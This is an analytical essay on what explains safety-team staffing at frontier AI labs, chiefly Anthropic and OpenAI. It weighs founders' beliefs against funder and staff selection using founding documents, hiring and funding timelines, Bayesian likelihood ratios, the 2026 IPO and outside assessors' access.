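Liability strengthens the S-1's evidence of commercial motive more than its evidence that leaders fear existential risk. The State of AI correctly argues that Anthropic could talk about existential risk for five years with little consequence, whereas a prospectus is a legal statement to people deciding whether to buy its shares. But shareholders generally sue over risks that a company failed to mention, and have much less reason to sue over warnings that were too strong. Liability therefore gives Anthropic a reason to list every danger it can think of, including human extinction, whether or not its leaders worry about it. A claim that safety attracts customers, by contrast, makes the shares look more valuable and could get the company into trouble if it were false.

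The warnings may harm the company, for example through the political backlash that Stanciuc described. But the company had already taken the same stance in public many times, so repeating it in a filing adds little harm.

Anthropic's early documents are more trustworthy about its past than later statements, but much vaguer. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei said an obsession with safety had been in the company's "DNA from the start". This claim is far clearer than anything in the 2021 certificate, but he was looking back over five years in front of investors who had just heard the company present safety as part of its identity. The committee in the Series A documents is valuable evidence because Anthropic's later account of it refers to a contract that its investors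 had signed, and they would have noticed if the contract did not exist.

Private documents are usually more candid than public ones, but their candor also depends on the intended reader. Brockman's diary had no intended reader, his letter to Musk went to a hostile one, and Altman's email went to a potential donor with strong views on AI. Grouping all three as "private evidence" would hide these differences.

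Most of OpenAI's founding emails are public only because Musk sued, and no similar lawsuit has made Anthropic's early correspondence public. The public record therefore shows OpenAI's founders haggling over control and deciding how to word things for recruits, while Anthropic's founders appear mainly in texts that the company prepared. Anthropic's founders may have been less calculating, or the difference may exist only because their emails are still private.

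The lawsuit also determined which of OpenAI's documents became public. Both sides looked for documents that would hurt the other, which is better than having one company choose them all. But the dispute was over the nonprofit, control and money, so a memo about how many safety researchers to hire would have helped neither side much. The absence of such a memo from the exhibits therefore does not show that nobody wrote one. Founders who followed the trial will probably put less in writing, which would make the next lab harder to study.

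### How far the documents support belief

A good case for belief-driven allocation relies on decisions that could have hurt the founders' interests, and leaves out the launch announcements. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when they were trying to sell their company. Brockman and Sutskever cited the danger of an AGI dictatorship to the donor they depended on, and lost his support. Anthropic's founders accepted a limit on shareholders' control in their first large funding round, before they had a product to sell. In all three cases, which involve different people and years, a leader's concern about AI seems to have affected how the lab was set up. Founders without that concern could have raised money more easily by doing none of this.

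The reply is that a founding text can be a way to attract funders and staff, and that even a commitment that constrains a lab may benefit it overall. An ethics board could reassure researchers who might otherwise leave after the sale to Google. A benefit committee could attract Tallinn's money and recruits from the AI safety community, where Anthropic found most of its early employees. Sutskever's email about recruitment is evidence for this view, since it shows that at least one lab's founders discussed their public principles as a way to attract staff.

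The reply works well against public announcements and the S-1, which a founder of any persuasion might have approved. It works less well against the 2017 letter to Musk, because a letter that upset the main donor is unlikely to have been written to please funders. Brockman's wish for independence is a better alternative explanation for the letter. Both accounts remain plausible for the ethics board and the benefit committee, and a founder could sincerely want such a body and also know that it would help with recruiting.

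But the decisions in these papers that required founders to give something up are all about control. Founders who fear that one person or company will misuse AGI might put great effort into a board and very little into a research team. Altman's June 2015 plan proposed starting with seven to ten people, but that number was for the whole lab.

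## Evidence from hiring timelines and funding-round dates

Hiring and funding dates can rule out some explanations, because a cause cannot follow its effect. If a lab had safety researchers before an investor had heard of it, that investor is not the reason the lab first hired them, though the investor's money may explain why the team later grew. This use of dates does not require judging a founder's sincerity, which is the main difficulty with founding documents.

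Dates are much less useful for confirming an explanation than for ruling one out. A leader's worry that began before the first safety hire may have caused that hire, but so may anything else that came earlier. This makes timing a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible but which cannot confirm it alone.

| Order of events | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
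| Safety hires, then a funder's first contact | The funder created the safety team | The funder paid for its growth |
| Safety hires, then the leader's worry | The leader's worry created the team | The team persuaded the leader to worry |
| The leader's worry, then a funder's first contact | The funder taught the leader to worry | The funder chose the lab because its leader was worried |
| Recruits' worry, then their hiring | The lab taught them to worry | They joined because of the leader, the work or the pay |

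Most published dates give only the latest time an event could have happened. A leader who warned about AI in 2015 was worried by then, and perhaps long before. If a lab announced an investment in May, the investor may have promised the money in January. So if a leader's recorded warning came before the first safety hire, the worry did too. But if the hire came before a funding announcement, the investor may still have been involved before the hire. To rule that out, a researcher needs the date of the first conversation about money, which labs rarely publish.

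### Anthropic

Sources disagree even about when Anthropic began. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei launched it in 2020, while Anthropic's own announcement of the same round dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. The later date fits better with OpenAI (2020), which announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei was leaving and that he and "a handful" of colleagues were still planning their new project.

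Anthropic (2021) announced its Series A the following May. By then at least nine other OpenAI employees had joined the two Amodeis, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Later headcounts come from The Information for 2023 and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took its figures from the company's registration filing.

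| Date | Event | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI announces the departures | |
| Early 2021 | The group founds Anthropic | |
| 28 May 2021 | Series A of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn | at least 11 |
| 29 April 2022 | Series B of $580 million, led by Sam Bankman-Fried | about 40 |
| Start of 2023 | | 85 |
| Late 2023 | Total raised passes $7 billion, including money from Amazon and Google | 300 |
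| End of 2024 | | about 940 |
| 30 September 2026 | | about 5,300 |

The sequence weakens the idea that Tallinn imposed an interest in safety on the founders. Anthropic's Series A announcement lists safety research that team members did before the company existed, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and work on learning from human preferences. Nolan reports that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and that most early employees came from the AI safety community. Many belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose followers came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Staff selection therefore passes its hoop test, since the recruits were worried about AI before they joined.

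Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is even less likely to have created the safety team. When he invested, Anthropic had about 40 staff and had already published research on interpreting and steering language models. Three of the six investors named in his round had also invested in the Series A. The round raised $14.5 million per employee, but Anthropic planned to spend the money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure", so the amount is a poor guide to how many safety researchers the investors wanted.

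FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 offers a small test of Bankman-Fried's influence. If Anthropic had employed safety researchers mainly to satisfy him, it could have started cutting them then. Instead, its total staff more than tripled the next year, and nobody reported large cuts to the safety team. This is evidence against continuing pressure from Bankman-Fried. But Anthropic already had his money, so the bankruptcy is little help in judging whether his investment made the team's growth possible.

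Amazon and Google invested too late to explain why Anthropic has a safety team, but their money could still explain the team's size. Anthropic raised $704 million in its Series A and Series B, then more than $6 billion in the next year and a half or so. Parameter, an investment news site, reports later commitments of up to $40 billion from Google's parent and $33 billion from Amazon.

If this money had determined how fast Anthropic hired, growth should have accelerated when it arrived, but there was no obvious jump. Total staff grew about 3.1-fold a year between the Series B and the start of 2023, 3.5-fold during 2023, 3.1-fold in 2024 and 2.7-fold a year from then until September 2026. However, Anthropic could not have kept tripling its staff without new money, and the founders may have hired quickly in early 2023 because they expected to get it.

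Other companies' figures for 2023 also suggest that funding and headcount are only loosely related. The video company Synthesia grew from 139 to 300 employees that year, having raised $156 million in total. Anthropic reached the same headcount with about 45 times as much funding. OpenAI grew from 375 employees to 770, and Cohere, another developer of language models, from 150 to 275. Because other AI companies were growing quickly too, a researcher should not credit a particular investor with all of Anthropic's growth. These figures count all employees, so they don't show how many worked on safety.

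### OpenAI

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges from nine donors. It introduced nine founding members and described none of them as a safety researcher. In 2016, Brockman welcomed Paul Christiano, a doctoral student who had written extensively about AI safety, in *Team update*. OpenAI's *Team update August* named Dario Amodei as a new team member and mentioned his work on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". By January 2017, according to that month's *Team update*, OpenAI had 45 people and Christiano had gone from intern to full-time employee.

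The surviving copy of the August post has no year. In December 2020, Sam Altman thanked Amodei for "four and a half years" of work, which puts his arrival in mid-2016, although OpenAI rounded this up to nearly five years elsewhere in the same announcement. By either figure, Amodei arrived before March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017), a foundation that treated AI as a potential global catastrophe, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years.

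Open Philanthropy therefore did not cause OpenAI's first safety hires. OpenAI had also approached the foundation first, to ask about money for safety research. The foundation wrote that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned with us", partly because they were concerned about the risks of advanced AI. So the foundation chose to fund leaders who already shared its concern about those risks.

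The grant may still have affected later hiring. It was equivalent to about $220,000 a year for each of OpenAI's 45 employees, though OpenAI could spend it on anything. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from influence rather than the money itself. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the board, visit about once a week, encourage alignment research and help oversee safety. Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether this had made a concrete difference. In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, one commenter noted how hard it is to establish what a board member changed. Another recalled that Altman had treated the seat as a friendly invitation, which suggests that the funder was not dictating terms.

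The original donors made their pledges before any known safety hire, so the order of events does not weaken the case that they influenced safety staffing. One of them, Elon Musk, had already warned that with AI "we are summoning the demon" (SiliconANGLE, 2015).

The safety staff may also have helped bring in the 2017 grant. Amodei and Christiano advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters while working at OpenAI, and they shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. If they helped OpenAI approach the foundation, the staffing came first and helped produce the funding.

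Staff selection less easily explains what happened when these people left. Commenters on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread from the time, noted that Christiano had left too and wondered what alignment research remained. One replied that Jan Leike had recently joined to lead the alignment team. If worried employees were the only reason OpenAI did safety work, the work should have faded after they left, but OpenAI hired someone to lead it. That is some evidence that its leaders wanted a safety team, but it doesn't show how large a team they wanted.

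### Google DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board before they received Google's money but after they received Tallinn's. This order of events weakens the case that Google started the lab's interest in safety, but not the case that Tallinn did. Dating the first safety hires would require the researchers' own career histories.

xAI's sequence is the most awkward for belief-driven allocation. Musk was warning about AI before December 2015 and incorporated xAI in March 2023, but the company made a visible effort to recruit safety staff only in early 2026, after the Grok scandal. More than ten years separate the warnings from that effort.

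### Hiring in expectation of money

A serious weakness in all this reasoning is that people act on what they expect. A founder with an investor's verbal promise can hire safety researchers months before the money arrives. The published dates will then place the hiring before the funding, even though the promise caused the hiring.

Suppose that half of all labs where leaders' beliefs drove staffing would hire safety researchers before announcing any funding. If only 5% of labs where funders drove staffing would do the same, observing this order would favour the belief explanation by 10 to 1. But if 40% of the funder-driven labs would do so, because their founders hired once funding had been promised, the ratio would fall to 1.25 to 1, and the order would provide almost no evidence for the belief explanation.

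OpenAI announced the departures only 150 days before Anthropic announced its Series A. In that time the founders set up a company, recruited staff and negotiated a $124 million investment. Some recruits had committed themselves even earlier, since the "handful" of colleagues were planning the project before the company existed. The date someone became an Anthropic employee is therefore weak evidence of when, or why, they decided to go.

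Christiano's departure counts against the idea that the promise of money pulled the group out of OpenAI. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that he left at about the same time and started a separate organisation, the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic's investors had no obvious reason to finance his departure. Something at OpenAI was probably pushing safety researchers out, whether or not Tallinn was also encouraging some of them to leave.

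Private records could settle more of this, especially the first message to Tallinn about investing and any job offers that depended on the round closing. If the founders resigned before they had spoken to an investor, money did not prompt them to leave. If Tallinn had promised his support in the autumn of 2020, his promise came before the resignations, and the published order of events is misleading.

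If funders choose founders who are already worried about safety, even a complete set of dates would not show whether the founders' beliefs or the funders' choices determined safety staffing. Under both explanations, the worry comes first, then the money, then the safety hires. Open Philanthropy's description of OpenAI's leaders suggests that some funders do choose this way, and Dario Amodei said he was thrilled to have investors who supported Anthropic's mission. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to find out whether the founders could have raised similar sums from people who didn't care about safety.

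### A network older than the labs

Evidence about the order of events can hardly count against the common-cause explanation, because the relationships it relies on are older than all of these labs except DeepMind. On 27 October 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, discussed its strategy with three other members of the effective altruism community: Karnofsky; Dario Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford; and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student (MIRI 2014). Karnofsky says in MIRI's transcript that he called the meeting because he often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about the institute's strategy, which they thought was bad.

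Amodei was discussing how to reduce the risks from AI with a future funder of OpenAI more than two years before OpenAI existed. The connection extends to Anthropic's investors, because Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main source of money, took part in Anthropic's Series A. The same circle of people could have led a founder to worry about AI, provided a willing investor and suggested researchers to hire. Every dated event at the labs in this sequence would then be a consequence of something earlier.

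But members of a network can disagree, as the people at that meeting did, and belonging to one does not require anyone to start a company. The 2013 conversation makes a common cause plausible, but it does not show that the founders' beliefs had no effect of their own. A researcher could look for decisions that divided people from the circle, such as whether to leave OpenAI in 2020, and check whether their beliefs about risk explain the difference.

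### What hiring data measure

No public record lists when each lab hired each safety researcher, so a timeline has to use indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, and a separate database of AI companies' staff and funding. The archive is valuable because nobody can edit it later to suit a story about the company's values. The archive does not cover Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

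Job postings show the staff a lab wants, which may differ from the staff it has. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, warn that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet. One listing may lead to ten hires or none. In March 2026, research jobs made up 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's. Those figures combine safety research with work on making models more capable and leave out safety jobs in policy or security.

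Comparing a lab's safety vacancies with its safety headcount can help explain why the headcount fell, which the headcount alone cannot do. If staff numbers fall while vacancies increase, people are probably leaving faster than the lab can replace them, which fits staff selection. If both fall together, someone has probably decided to spend less, which points to leaders or funders. The method would fail if a lab left old advertisements online or filled safety jobs through personal contacts without advertising them. Anthropic may often have hired through contacts, because its early recruits came from such a small community.

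Staff profiles on sites such as LinkedIn go back further, but people write them for future employers and may revise them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have used the title "member of technical staff" for many kinds of researcher and engineer, so it is often unclear from a profile whether someone works on safety.

OpenAI's early team posts avoid this problem because they record how the company described recruits when they arrived. But Christiano appears in two of them, first as a new team member and then as a former intern, so he could be counted twice. Amodei is harder to classify. OpenAI introduced him in 2016 as both a lead author of a speech-recognition system and a safety researcher, and by 2020 he was vice president of research and had helped to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. His departure could therefore be counted as the loss of a safety researcher or a capabilities researcher, depending on which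 job is used to classify him.

A hiring date also doesn't show what someone believed when hired, as Tom Brown's case illustrates. In the January 2017 post, OpenAI described him as a start-up founder who had written algorithms to help people meet, and did not mention safety. He later co-founded Anthropic. He may have cared about AI risk all along, or his colleagues may have persuaded him after he arrived. The staff-selection explanation requires that he cared before he was hired.

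### The 2026 listing as a test

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reported that Google bought about $10 billion of stock and Broadcom, a supplier, about $1 billion.

The listing brought in many new owners, but the seven founders kept their 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered the public only one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). So ownership has changed while the founders' voting control has stayed roughly the same. Both are possible causes of safety staffing, and at these labs one rarely changes without the other.

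| Explanation | Prediction for safety staffing after the listing |
|---|---|
| Belief-driven allocation | It stays on its earlier trend unless the founders' views change |
| Funder selection | It falls below trend as shareholders who want returns gain influence, and safety vacancies fall too |
| Staff selection | It falls if safety-minded employees leave or stop applying, while vacancies stay open |
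| Reverse causation | It changes first, and the founders' public statements follow |
| Common cause | It falls if the founders lose touch with the AI safety community, whoever owns the shares |
| Commercial motive | It follows customers' demands, with more growth in testing than in research on catastrophe |

The new shareholders have no votes, which weakens this test of funder selection. Safety staffing might stay on trend because the founders' beliefs determine it, or because the new owners cannot make the founders change it. Suppose the chance of it staying on trend is 80% if beliefs drive staffing and 60% if funders do. Staying on trend would then favour the belief explanation by only 1.3 to 1, while a fall below trend would favour the funder explanation by 2 to 1.

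Investors can also exert pressure without voting. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors, and that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their online marketplaces. Anthropic stated in its S-1 that the holders of its non-voting stock are primarily strategic business partners. Those partners could still influence the company through prices and contracts. A falling share price might matter too, because Anthropic pays its employees partly in stock.

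Labs probably no longer need funders to make safety hiring affordable. Anthropic spent about $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026 and ended that period with more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. It also owed hundreds of billions for computing, but safety salaries are tiny by comparison. If safety staffing falls now, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason.

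A special class of stock gives employees votes on a limited set of matters, and Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that employees and founders together could overrule the trust that elects most of the board. If staff pressure sustains safety work, it might show in how employees vote as well as in who resigns.

The result may also depend on whether researchers track the number of safety staff or their share of the workforce, because Anthropic is growing so fast that the number could rise while the share falls.

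The founders knew about the listing long before it happened and could have adjusted their hiring in advance, so the comparison should start well before the S-1 of October 2026. Former employees and people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, so a decline after November might only continue an older one. The company has not published the safety headcount that would serve as a baseline. Epoch AI's archive can supply a baseline for vacancies, and saved copies of staff profiles might supply a rough one for employees.

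SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, but its listing is of limited use as a comparison. xAI had already begun recruiting safety staff after the Grok scandal, which would obscure any effect of the new shareholders. Anthropic's listing is a better opportunity, provided that researchers define safety staff and choose a baseline period and a date for judging the result before they see the figures.

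## Combining the clues, and what better data would add

### Five clues about Anthropic

Anthropic is a good case for weighing the clues together because the inference from a leader's beliefs to a lab's safety staffing looks most natural there. The two explanations are belief-driven allocation and selection, which here covers both funder and staff selection. Belief-driven allocation starts with a probability of one third, or odds of 1 to 2, as in the earlier example of the chief executive's memo.

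The table gives each clue a range of likelihood ratios. A ratio above 1 favours belief-driven allocation and a ratio below 1 favours selection. The ranges are illustrative because nobody has data on how often such clues turn up at either kind of lab, and another researcher could reasonably choose a different range for any clue.

| Clue | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
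| The founders left OpenAI largely over safety | 1 | 2.5 | People who leave a job out of fear will probably spend money on safety, but worried funders would back the same people |
| The Series A documents provided for a committee that would elect directors | 0.5 | 3 | This favours belief if the founders pressed it on investors, and funder selection if Jaan Tallinn asked for it |
| Most early employees came from the AI safety community | 0.5 | 1 | Staff selection predicts this directly, but a worried leader would recruit from the same place |
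| The lead investor, Tallinn, had warned about AI for years | 0.6 | 1 | Funder selection needs an investor like this, but worried founders would also find him the easiest to approach |
| Anthropic kept growing after its investor FTX collapsed | 1 | 1.5 | This counts against pressure from one funder, but Anthropic already had the money |

The lowest ratios multiply to 0.15 and the highest to 11.25. The probability of belief-driven allocation therefore ranges from 7% to 85%. For someone who started at 50%, the range would be 13% to 92%.

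Few people would pick the extreme value for every clue, but the result still depends heavily on the committee when a researcher uses the middle of the range (the geometric mean) for every other clue. It is 21% if the committee has a ratio of 0.5 and 61% if it has a ratio of 3. Finding out who proposed the committee would therefore help more than another interview with Dario Amodei about his motives.

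Treating funder selection and staff selection as one explanation also loses some of the information in the clues. The collapse of FTX, for example, provides almost no evidence about whether employees caused the hiring.

### Clues that share a source

A researcher may multiply the clues' likelihood ratios only if the clues are independent under each explanation, meaning that if we assume the explanation is true, seeing one clue doesn't change the chance of seeing another. Three independent clues with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27, which raises a prior of one third to about 93%. If all three repeat one source, the combined ratio is only 3, which raises the same prior to 60%.

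Most real clues are partly independent of one another. Suppose each clue has a 60% chance of appearing under belief-driven allocation and a 20% chance under selection, but once the first appears, each later one has a 50% chance of being a copy of it. The chance of seeing the second clue is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% under belief and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% under selection. This lowers the likelihood ratio of the second clue from 3 to 1.33, and the same is true of the third. Together the three clues have a ratio of about 5.3, which raises the probability of belief-driven allocation from its prior to 73%.

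The Anthropic clues overlap too. Most of the evidence on the founders' motives and the early employees' backgrounds comes from one reporter's interviews with former employees. Tallinn's investment and the committee were parts of the same deal. And people who would leave OpenAI over safety are also the most likely to want such a committee, so finding that they had one adds less evidence than it would for other founders.

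Suppose the researcher counts the departure and the committee as one clue, and the recruits' background and Tallinn's warnings as another, since those last two may reflect the same circle of people. If the researcher keeps only the most extreme ratio from each pair, the range for belief-driven allocation shrinks from 7–85% to 11–69%. The range narrows because the evidence is weaker than it seemed and moves the prior less in either direction, not because the researcher has learned more about Anthropic.

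### When belief and selection both operate

So far we have assumed that only one explanation could be true. Suppose instead that it is equally likely that only belief mattered, that only selection mattered, or that both did. A researcher finds one clue that is three times as likely if belief contributed (60% against 20%) and another that is three times as likely if selection contributed. If only one of the two could have mattered, these clues would cancel out. Because both could have, the probability that both did rises from 33% to 60%, and the probability of each other possibility falls to 20%.

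That is probably closer to the truth about Anthropic, but process tracing is poor at showing how much each contributed. The five clues would look much the same whether an unworried leader would have made Anthropic's safety team a tenth smaller or less than half its size.

Documents occasionally contain a useful number. If one showed that Anthropic's investors had budgeted for 10 safety hires and the founders had insisted on 25, the difference of 15 would roughly measure the founders' contribution to that decision, but not to the size of the safety team five years later, after many other decisions.

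### Choosing clues after the outcome

Anyone who picks clues about Anthropic today already knows that it became famous for safety research. Suppose the public record contains 20 independent clues, ten with a ratio of 2 and ten with a ratio of one half. Together they cancel out, and the probability of belief-driven allocation stays at 33%. But an analyst who picks five of the favourable clues will report 94%, and one who picks five of the unfavourable clues will report less than 2%, even though both could defend every ratio they used.

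Readers may not be able to detect this. Collier notes that researchers writing up their work sometimes overstate how well their findings fit with what they knew before, which makes it hard to tell where they started.

One remedy is to state predictions before seeing the evidence. It is too late to do this for most of Anthropic's early history, but it would work for future events and for records that are still private, such as drafts of the Series A documents. For example, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote of a push to "redouble efforts on our safety and alignment work". (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models.) If a leader's commitments affect staffing, safety jobs should make up a larger share of Anthropic's vacancies a year later. A researcher could decide now which jobs count as safety jobs and how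 large a rise would confirm the prediction. Even a rise that large would not show that Amodei's beliefs were responsible, because the essay may have been partly a response to an employee's resignation.

Some methodologists see less need for advance predictions. Collier reports in a 2019 note that Fairfield and Charman used Bayesian reasoning to justify the usual practice of moving back and forth between evidence and explanations. In principle they have a point, since a memo is equally probable under an explanation whether the researcher thought of the explanation before or after reading the memo. But their argument depends on the researcher weighing the memo fairly and not leaving out other memos. Writing predictions down first helps protect against the researcher's bias.

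Another remedy is to divide the work. One person would collect every clue that meets a fixed rule, such as every dated document about Anthropic's hiring or funding before 2023. Others would estimate how probable each clue is under each explanation, and a third group would do the arithmetic and report how much the estimates differed. It would be hard to disguise Anthropic from anyone who follows AI, but a start-up lawyer who didn't know which company the question was about could still estimate how often investors, rather than founders, propose outside control of a board.

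### From Anthropic to other labs

Even a firm conclusion about Anthropic might not apply elsewhere. Its founders could act on their worry because they started a new company and found investors who accepted their terms. Demis Hassabis might be just as worried but still need Google's approval for a budget. Elon Musk argued that a curious AI would be safe, so his worry gave him less reason to hire safety researchers.

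The effect of a leader's beliefs on safety staffing also depends on the supply of researchers. When Anthropic began, its founders could recruit from a community they already knew, and few other companies were competing for it. A later founder with the same beliefs would find many of those people already employed, some of them at Anthropic. Equally worried leaders might therefore add 50 safety researchers at one lab and five at another.

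### Yearly counts of safety staff

A yearly panel would record each lab's safety staff on the same date and under the same definition. Collier makes the general argument for such records, which is that researchers need good snapshots at a series of moments before they can trace a change. The panel should also list who joined, who left and whose jobs the lab reclassified, because a team that stays at 100 people may have lost nobody or may have lost and replaced 40.

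These counts would make it less of a problem that there are more possible causes than labs. Five labs over eight years would provide 40 observations instead of five, and researchers could examine how staffing changed after a change in leader, investor or customer base. But 40 observations would provide much less information than 40 separate labs, because most of this year's safety staff were also there last year. The counts also would not help researchers isolate the effects of traits that never change. Anthropic will have the same founders every year, so researchers still could not separate the effect of their backgrounds from the effects of everything else that is permanent about Anthropic.

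### Requests for staff, and the answers

Budget and headcount requests would do more to weaken the premise that nobody observes what a lab would have done otherwise. Suppose the head of safety asks for 40 new posts, the finance chief recommends 20 and the chief executive approves 35. The finance chief's figure is a reasonable estimate of what the lab would have approved without the chief executive's intervention, so the chief executive added about 15 posts. A large lab makes many such decisions each year, so researchers would also have more to study than one staffing figure per lab.

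But people ask for what they expect to get. Under an unsympathetic chief executive, the same head of safety might request only ten posts and receive all ten. The records would show perfect agreement, although the chief executive's attitude had prevented 30 hires. Researchers would therefore need early drafts of requests, or interviews with the people who decided not to send them. They would also need the reasons for each decision, because a chief executive might approve 35 posts out of fear of catastrophe or because a bank had asked for more testing.

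### Asking applicants and leavers

Surveys of applicants and leavers would address the premise that the possible causes occur together. The most useful people to ask are researchers with offers from two labs, who could say whether Amodei's views or friends at Anthropic mattered more to their choice. The survey should come before they start work, because new employees may soon learn to give the reason their employer prefers.

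Leavers are harder to survey because some will fear for their shares or their next job, so an outside organisation should collect the answers and keep them anonymous. The questions also need care. When METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, it criticised a survey of the company's staff for its sample size, the detail of its questions and their framing. That survey was about AI speeding up research, a less personal subject than why someone quit.

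A lab could even run an experiment by writing to 1,000 safety researchers and including the chief executive's views on catastrophe in a random half of the letters. If more of that half applied, the difference would estimate how much the leader's stated views add to recruitment. This would work badly for Amodei, whose views most safety researchers already know, and better for a less famous executive.

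### Staff beliefs and political donations

Measuring employees' beliefs separately from their leaders' would also help to separate causes that usually occur together. Pho and Waldron's August 2026 analysis of political donations is a start. Alex Bores, a candidate in a congressional primary in New York, supported the right of states to pass AI safety laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted him to lose, but OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to him and to groups backing him. At Anthropic, workers and executives donated to the same side.

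OpenAI is therefore the more useful lab for separating the influence of staff from that of leaders. If employees' concern were enough to sustain safety teams, OpenAI's should have been fairly secure, yet several closed between 2024 and 2026. This is only weak evidence against staff selection, because the largest donors are not a random sample of employees and may not work on safety, and a person can support state regulation without fearing catastrophe. Brockman's opposition to one candidate is also a poor measure of his beliefs about risk.

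Donations also come after hiring, so they cannot show whether people already held their views when hired or acquired them through the gradual influence that Hudson found among executives. It would be better to survey leaders and staff every year with the same questions about risk, starting when each person receives a job offer.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes,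 but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

People with this access could probably count safety staff, since a headcount does not obviously belong to any of those categories, and they might see some headcount decisions. But lawyers' advice on the Series A negotiations would be privileged. The assessors also arrived more than five years after those negotiations, so they would depend on whatever records the company had kept.

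METR's first results also suggest that an outside assessor may see important evidence that it cannot publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which would include an unpublished headcount. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe many of them in general terms.

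A company's formal rights over a review are a poor guide to how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. However, they had seen only the company's internal risk report. Assessors with deeper access will come across more information that a company wants to keep secret, which may include records of spending on research staff.

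### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangements are less promising for this purpose because none of the assessors' assignments covers staffing or budgets. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, all of whom are to examine the alignment, safeguards or monitoring of its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months on whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent on OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR is to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire the inner workings of models.

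Restrictions on talking to employees are another obstacle. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to speak to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

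Suppose a safety researcher told Apollo Research that managers had refused to replace three colleagues who left. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo Research could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm something, Apollo Research could report that and explain how the lack of confirmation limited its conclusions. A refusal to confirm would be a weak clue, since a company may decline to discuss staffing for many reasons.

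### A wider audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would come much closer to what a process tracer needs. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, and could see governance records, see how computing power is allocated and interview staff. The paper also recommends periodic assessments of slow-changing features such as governance and safety culture. An auditor could count safety staff at the same time. Auditors could restrict the most sensitive material to part of their team and publish a summary.

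These audits are meant to establish whether a company is safe, so auditors might not ask why its safety team is the size it is. But an auditor who had already read the headcount decisions could publish a few useful details, such as how many safety posts managers requested, how many the chief executive approved and who objected. This would do the company little harm, because none of these details would reveal how a model works.

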